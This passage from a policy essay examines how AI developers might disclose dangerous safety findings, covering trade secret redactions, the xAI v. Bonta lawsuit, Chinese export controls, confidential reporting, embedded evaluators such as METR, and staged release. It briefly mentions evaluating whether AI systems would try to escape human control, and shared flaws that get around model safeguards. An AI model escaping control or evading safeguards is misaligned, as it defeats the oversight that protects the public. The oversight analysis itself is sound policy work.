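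Buccafusco and colleagues prefer limits on secrecy for particular kinds of information. One proposal they discuss would have the US Food and Drug Administration release safety data on approved drugs to researchers who agree not to use it commercially. Patents already reward the companies that developed the drugs, so releasing the data should do little to discourage drug development. AI developers rarely have patents to rely on, but a similar rule could cover safety test results but not training methods.

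### Competitive leads and hazards

The redaction clause in the American laws does not distinguish between two kinds of secret. Some redactions protect a competitive lead, and publishing the information would mainly cost the developer money. Others keep dangerous information from attackers, and publishing it would hurt people who had no part in the decision. The table sorts what the developer in the hospital example might redact.

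| Redacted information | Who would misuse or exploit it | Who should still see it | When the reason for secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training technique that improved the model's programming | Competitors | Regulators and auditors | When competitors have an equally good technique |
| The instructions and tools that produced the successful attacks | Attackers | Regulators, software makers and other AI developers | When hospitals have installed a defence |
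| The 40% success rate | Attackers to some extent, if it tells them the model is worth trying | Regulators, hospitals and usually the public | Normally at release |

A developer has the most to lose if a rival laboratory learns its training technique, but that rival may need the attack instructions to test its own model. Economists would also weigh the two kinds of secret differently. Forcing a developer to publish the training technique would spread a useful idea but reduce the reward for finding the next one, and a government could make up for that loss with money. Publishing the attack instructions could lead to harm that money can't undo, such as an attack on a hospital.

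A single exemption lets a commercial redaction pass as a safety measure. The developer might hide the 40% figure because it would alarm customers, but say it did so for public safety. Outsiders couldn't dismiss that explanation, because a success rate would sometimes help attackers. Hattingh proposes that developers should not be allowed to redact a trade secret the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, except for safety or national security. The law would then distinguish the two kinds of secret, but developers would also have a reason to relabel commercial redactions as safety ones. His second proposal, to let the state challenge redactions, is therefore necessary for the first to work. Companies already face such challenges when they claim secrecy for hazardous chemicals.

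Under the three disclosure laws, a developer also "may" redact dangerous details but is not required to. A company that wanted publicity could publish the attack instructions in full without breaking any of these laws.

### What the US Constitution allows

The Fifth Amendment limits how far American states can narrow the trade secret exemption. It forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property. Whether a disclosure requirement counts as a taking depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably have expected the government to respect the secret.

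Hattingh explains the rule through two cases. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish data about pesticides. The Court held that publishing data Monsanto had submitted under an earlier promise of secrecy would be a taking, but that publishing data it submitted after the promise ended would not. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and struck down a law that let a state publish the ingredients of cigarettes. Nobody had promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court thought they could expect it because American law had traditionally allowed such secrecy.

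He worries that today's AI laws are creating the same expectation. If developers can redact every trade secret for ten years, they could then argue that a stricter law takes their property. New York's law weakens this argument a little by stating that officials may require more publication later. A state could also pay compensation, as the federal government does for some secrecy orders, or make disclosure a condition of a benefit that developers are free to refuse. Confidential disclosure to a regulator is much less of a problem, because the secret keeps most of its commercial value unless the regulator leaks it.

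The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak, but courts are more lenient towards rules that require factual statements in a commercial setting. Under the test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about advertising by lawyers, a state can generally require such statements if they are uncontroversial and the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome. A rule that made developers list their safety tests would probably pass more easily than one that made them give their opinion on whether AI threatens humanity.

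A lawsuit over another California law is testing both limits. Since January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, with no exemption for trade secrets. xAI, which develops the Grok models, argues that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found xAI had the right to sue but had described its secrets too abstractly to show a likely taking.

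xAI's position is harder because its competitors have complied. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI has to explain why its own case is different. Its better argument may be about timing. The law also covers systems that developers released before it existed, when, like Monsanto under the earlier promise, they had less reason to expect disclosure.

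xAI appealed. A brief opposing the company in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the summaries are commercial speech and that the *Zauderer* test should apply. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its own brief, which argues that the public needs more information about AI systems than their developers choose to give. On 18 November, xAI asked the appeals court to reverse the judge's decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. A win for xAI would make it harder for states to require disclosure without a trade secret exemption. A loss would tell states less about safety methods, because a general description of training data reveals much less than a description of how a test works.

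### China's draft export controls

China has proposed rules that restrict disclosure instead of requiring it. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to run a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

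Exempting published information from export controls makes sense, because a licence requirement can't keep a published method in the country. American export rules also exempt published information. But the exemption can lead companies to publish methods they would otherwise keep secret. Suppose a Chinese company could earn $10 million abroad by selling a secret method, or $6 million by publishing it and selling services to its users. Without controls, it keeps the method secret. If it has only a 50% chance of getting an export licence, keeping the secret earns it $5 million on average. It therefore publishes, and the controls end up spreading a technology that officials wanted to contain.

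The strength of this reward depends on what "already" means. If the exemption covers anything public on the day of export, the reward is permanent. If it covers only what was public when the final rules took effect, the reward ends on that day, although companies might hurry to publish before then, as Nintendo hurried to file patents before the American law changed. The freedom to sell access over the internet also weakens the reward, because a company can keep its model on Chinese servers, earn money abroad and publish nothing, though foreign customers could then try to distil the model.

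The American disclosure laws create a weaker version of the same incentive. They don't count the risk from information a model gives out if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This makes sense for information in an old textbook, because the model adds little to what an attacker could already learn. But if somebody publishes a new method of attack, a developer whose model explains that method may no longer have to report the danger. Lawmakers could limit both exemptions to information that was public before a fixed date, and require individual review of newer publications. That would remove the reward for publishing a dangerous method, although it couldn't make the method secret again.

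## Disclosure bargains that could be built

Disclosure laws set the same minimum for every developer. In a *disclosure bargain*, a developer reveals information to a defined audience in return for payment, protection or permission. The table compares six designs by what the developer reveals, to whom, what it receives, who checks its claim, and what happens if someone breaks the agreement.

| Design | What the developer reveals | To whom | What it receives | Who checks | On breach |
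|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | The method | Everyone | A temporary exclusive right | Patent examiners and courts | The owner sues the copier |
| Government purchase | The method, and any artefact | The state | Money | Bidders or official experts | The state reclaims the money |
| Confidential report | A finding and the evidence for it | A coordinator, then defenders | Legal protection | The coordinator's experts | The protection ends |
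| Evaluators inside the laboratory | Internal evidence | The evaluators, who publish conclusions | Public trust | The evaluators | Access ends, and the evaluators can say why |
| Sharing among companies | Flaws, threats and capabilities | Competitors | The same from them | Competitors | Others share less |
| Staged release | More detail at each stage | A widening audience | Time and credit | Outside reviewers | Reviewers refuse further delay |

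### Patents

Patents are a poor fit for dangerous AI because they publish the method and are hard to enforce when a rival uses it inside its own data centre. If the holder has a 5% chance of detecting a copy and would then win $20 million, the patent has an expected value of $1 million against that rival. The government could stop publication with a secrecy order, but that would leave the inventor without a patent or customers.

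American patent law excludes many AI methods. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. A mathematical attack on a cipher would be hard to patent under that rule.

Patent law also excludes discoveries that AI makes by itself. Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a container and a flashing light that he said his AI system had invented. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against him because only a person can be an inventor. Sprankling points out that an invention made with little or no human help therefore enters the public domain unless its owner keeps it as a trade secret. As AI does more of the research, patent law gives developers less reason to disclose.

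### Government purchase

In 1839 the French government granted pensions to Louis Daguerre and his late partner's son in return for their photographic process, and then published it. The economist Michael Kremer used this example in 1998 to propose that governments buy patents and let everyone use the inventions. The hard part is the price, because the inventor will exaggerate and officials know too little to argue. Kremer's answer was an auction:

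1. Companies study the patent and submit sealed bids.
2. The government offers the inventor a price based on the bids, raised by a markup because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners.
3. If the inventor accepts, the government normally lets everyone use the invention for free. In a few cases, chosen at random, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead.

The random sales give companies a reason to bid what they think a patent is worth, since a company that bids too much may have to pay more than that. Suppose three companies bid $100 million, $90 million and $60 million. The government sets the price at the second-highest bid, pays the inventor double that, and sells one patent in ten to the highest bidder at the set price. The inventor receives $180 million. The government gets $90 million back a tenth of the time, so its average cost is $171 million.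 The highest bidder gains $10 million if the sale goes ahead, or $1 million on average, so it will not spend more than $1 million studying the patent. More frequent sales would make the bids better informed but leave more inventions in private hands.

Kremer's auction works because a patent is already public. Bidders for a secret have to see it or guess its value. If three bidders see an attack method and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, there is a 14% chance that it leaks before the sale. The auction must also occasionally sell to the highest bidder, to give bidders a reason to bid what they think the method is worth, and such a sale would put the method in private hands.

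Bids would also reflect what the secret is worth to the bidder, not how much harm it could do. A software maker might pay $1 million to learn of a flaw that could cost its customers $500 million, while a criminal group might pay $20 million. No fixed markup on the software maker's bid would give a sensible price. The government could instead have its experts appraise the secret inside sealed hardware, or pay by formula, as the Atomic Energy Commission did for weapon inventions. A formula based on the cost of the discovery and the developer's losses from staying silent is cruder than an auction but needs no bidders.

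The main objection is that the buyer may want the attack for itself. In 2016 the FBI paid outsiders for a way into the locked iPhone of a gunman who had attacked an office party in San Bernardino. The US government has a review process for deciding whether to tell companies about security flaws it knows about. The FBI said it could not submit this one because it had paid to use the tool but had not bought the details of how it worked.

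Under a better contract, a civilian agency would buy the method itself, and the manufacturer would get the details by a fixed date. Spies might still keep a copy, but it would lose its value as the manufacturer's customers installed the fix.

### Confidential reporting and the aviation record

The state disclosure laws require some reports but do not send them to the people who could build a defence. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a system designed to do that. A *dual-use capability* here is one that poses a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make a biological weapon, though it may also have defensive uses. The system has three roles:

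- *finders*, such as AI developers and independent researchers, report a capability
- a *coordinator* inside the US government receives the reports and picks out the important ones
- *defenders*, which are working groups of agencies with a named leader for each kind of risk, analyse the reports and respond

Under the proposal, defenders learn of a capability before the public does, to give them as much time as possible to prepare. In one example, a model is found before release to be good at cyberattacks, and the government and the developer use that ability to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out computing power can help by tightening security and keeping records.

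O'Brien and colleagues warn that if the definition of a reportable capability is vague, companies afraid of being punished for silence might report everything and swamp the coordinator, while others might say nothing because they are unsure whether the law protects a particular report. The plan also built on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so a new version would need Congress to pass a law.

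Aviation shows how much the protection matters. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier but had reported it only within their company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports.

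A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided it involved no crime or accident. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the report. It has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. Flying has become much safer in the decades since the program began, but better aircraft and training contributed, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the reports. NASA warns that the reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report.

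An AI version would lack two features of the aviation scheme. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a few laboratories could have produced a report about a leading model, and the details would often identify which one. An AI coordinator would also have to keep many reports secret, whereas NASA publishes its reports.

Selective reporting is a bigger problem for AI than for aviation, because a pilot who flies at the wrong height knows that a controller may have noticed, whereas a laboratory may be the only witness to its own test. As with redactions, a laboratory gains by staying silent if it is unlikely to be caught. If reporting a finding would cost it $5 million in delays, a 10% chance of a $20 million penalty for hiding the finding is not enough to make it report. An independent person inside the laboratory could raise that chance to 50%, which would be enough.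 Protection from penalties should therefore cover only findings that the laboratory reports before anyone else does.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Two laboratories have begun to admit outsiders of this kind. In October 2026 Anthropic started giving employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The table compares Anthropic's terms with those OpenAI gave Apollo Research and Transluce, which both study how AI models misbehave.

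| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
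| What evaluators may say about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they affected the conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

The Anthropic column draws partly on *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), which reports that the company cannot block METR's conclusions. Apollo's terms come from its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and from statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

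OpenAI's terms are narrower. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable. Apollo's team can talk freely only to staff OpenAI approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. She said conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

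The restriction on Transluce is the most important one for dangerous capabilities, because such a capability usually appears first in a model that the company has not released, and Transluce could not tell the public about it. Transluce will, however, give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes to that committee.

METR published its first results under the Anthropic agreement in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

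In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned that METR and Anthropic disagreed, but did not learn enough to judge who was right.

Critics doubt that evaluators like these are independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

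METR's willingness to disagree in public is some evidence against capture. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a laboratory can dismiss embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. A contract could narrow the difference by fixing the evaluators' term in advance and requiring the laboratory to notify the government if it cuts off their access.

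Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict should be public. No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so the verdict rests on judgement that outsiders can't examine. Her argument is strong for general claims about whether a model is safe, but weaker for claims about a specific attack, because an evaluator can test the attack on a copy of the target.

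Evaluators can also leak. A METR (2026) post on its own security describes two near-misses. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Laboratories can lower the risk by keeping the evidence on their own premises. OpenAI provides devices and workspace for Transluce's team, and Anthropic does the same for METR's, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

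### Sharing among companies

A competitor with a similar model may need a warning sooner than the government does. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Each company gives up a little secrecy in exchange for the others' warnings, but nobody outside the group checks whether a member holds something back.

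Antitrust law limits what members can safely discuss. American law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or output, and courts can treat an exchange of business plans as evidence of such an agreement. A company can tell the others which prompts defeated its safeguards. But if it also says it will delay its next model for six months to fix the problem, and two competitors then delay theirs, customers could argue that the three agreed to restrict supply.

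Antitrust law already leaves some room for companies to share information about cyber threats. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to break the law, and in 2015 Congress added an explicit exemption. The exemption covers threats to computer systems, so it would not clearly protect a conversation about a model that can design pathogens. It is also less dependable than a permanent law, because Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.

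A club of this kind also favours large companies. Members hear of a danger months before a start-up or a university does, and could use safety as an excuse to keep newcomers at a disadvantage. A government coordinator could reduce both problems by collecting each warning and passing it to every developer with a comparable model, without mentioning release dates, prices or computing plans. If a developer has weak security or publishes its models' weights, the coordinator could send it the fix first and share the dangerous details only if the developer needs them to test the fix.

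### Staged release

All these arrangements need a rule for what happens to the secret later. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, study algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. They favour releasing details in stages, with suspicious patterns in an algorithm's errors triggering the next stage. The company would then have to explain itself and, if necessary, reveal more.

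The right audience for the same information can change over time. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorts what the British and American AI safety institutes might tell their counterparts abroad into three groups. Thurnherr recommends sharing evaluation standards and definitions of incidents by default, and deciding case by case whether to share detailed methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Pre-release test results belong in the third and most restricted group until the model is released, after which they are also decided case by case. Thurnherr notes that companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares too freely.

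Each stage of disclosure gives attackers another hint, and a developer that controls the timetable can keep postponing the final stage. The timetable should therefore depend partly on conditions such as how many users have installed a fix, and outside reviewers should have to approve any extension.

Until then, somebody also has to keep the full details safe, including from a developer that might alter or destroy them. If five trustees each hold a complete copy, and each has a 5% chance of being hacked during the year, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 23%. *Secret sharing*, a cryptographic technique, splits the information so that any three of the five trustees can rebuild it together, but two learn nothing. Thieves would then have to hack three trustees, and the chance of a leak falls to about 0.1%. Secret sharing protects the details only while they are stored, because people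 building a defence need to read them.

### A bargain for a defence that takes a year

Suppose a laboratory's unreleased model finds a way to take over a controller that thousands of water treatment plants use. The fault is in the hardware, so the plants have to replace the part, which takes a year. A workable bargain could combine government payment, confidential reporting, evaluators inside the laboratory and staged release:

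| When | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| First week | The coordinator, and evaluators working in the laboratory | The whole attack, which they test on a real controller |
| First month | The manufacturer and about ten organisations that can help | The fault, but not how the model found it |
| Months 2 to 9 | Water companies, the largest first | That they must replace the part |
| Month 9 | The public | The product's name and how serious the fault is |
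| Month 12 | The public | The fault and the method, unless reviewers allow up to three more months |

Until month 12, the laboratory keeps customers from using its model for this kind of attack, and the coordinator gives other developers what they need to block it in their own models. The attack code stays private even after month 12.

Suppose outsiders would find or steal the method at a rate of 0.5 a year, and each of the ten organisations leaks at a rate of 0.02 a year, for a total of 0.7. The secrecy-period formula then gives the secret a 50% chance of lasting the full year and a 70% chance of lasting six months, so the plants that serve the most people should go first. If a public announcement doubled the rate of outside discovery, making it on the first day would cut the chance of lasting a year to 30%, while waiting until month 9 would cut it to 44%. Orders to thousands of water companies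 would also attract some attention, so the true odds are probably worse.

In return, the laboratory gets protection from penalties over the finding, a time-stamped record that it was first, and money. If the laboratory spent $10 million on the discovery and lost $40 million in sales to the restrictions, the government might pay it $60 million, which leaves a $10 million reward. The government would pay half when the evaluators confirm the attack and half after month 12. The laboratory would lose the second half if it leaked the method or hid evidence that somebody else had it. It should still receive the second half if outsiders find the method independently, because otherwise it would lose $30 million by telling the coordinator that the secret was out.

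A reward for dangerous discoveries could encourage laboratories to create dangers. The government should therefore pay only for weaknesses in things that already exist, such as the controller, and never for a hazard the laboratory invented, such as a new pathogen.

Other parties can break the agreement too. The coordinator could give each organisation a slightly different version of the documents so that a leak could be traced, and the contract could make the organisation responsible pay damages. An intelligence agency might be tempted to keep the attack for use abroad. Telling the manufacturer in the first month limits how long the attack stays useful, and the manufacturer could go to court if officials ordered it to stop work on the replacement.

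The secret has only an even chance of lasting the year, so the manufacturer should first develop a temporary measure that plants can apply within a day, such as disconnecting the controllers from outside networks and running them by hand. This would be too expensive to keep up for twelve months. If the evaluators or the laboratory find signs that somebody else has the method, the coordinator would tell every remaining plant to disconnect immediately and publish whatever defenders need without waiting for the next stage.
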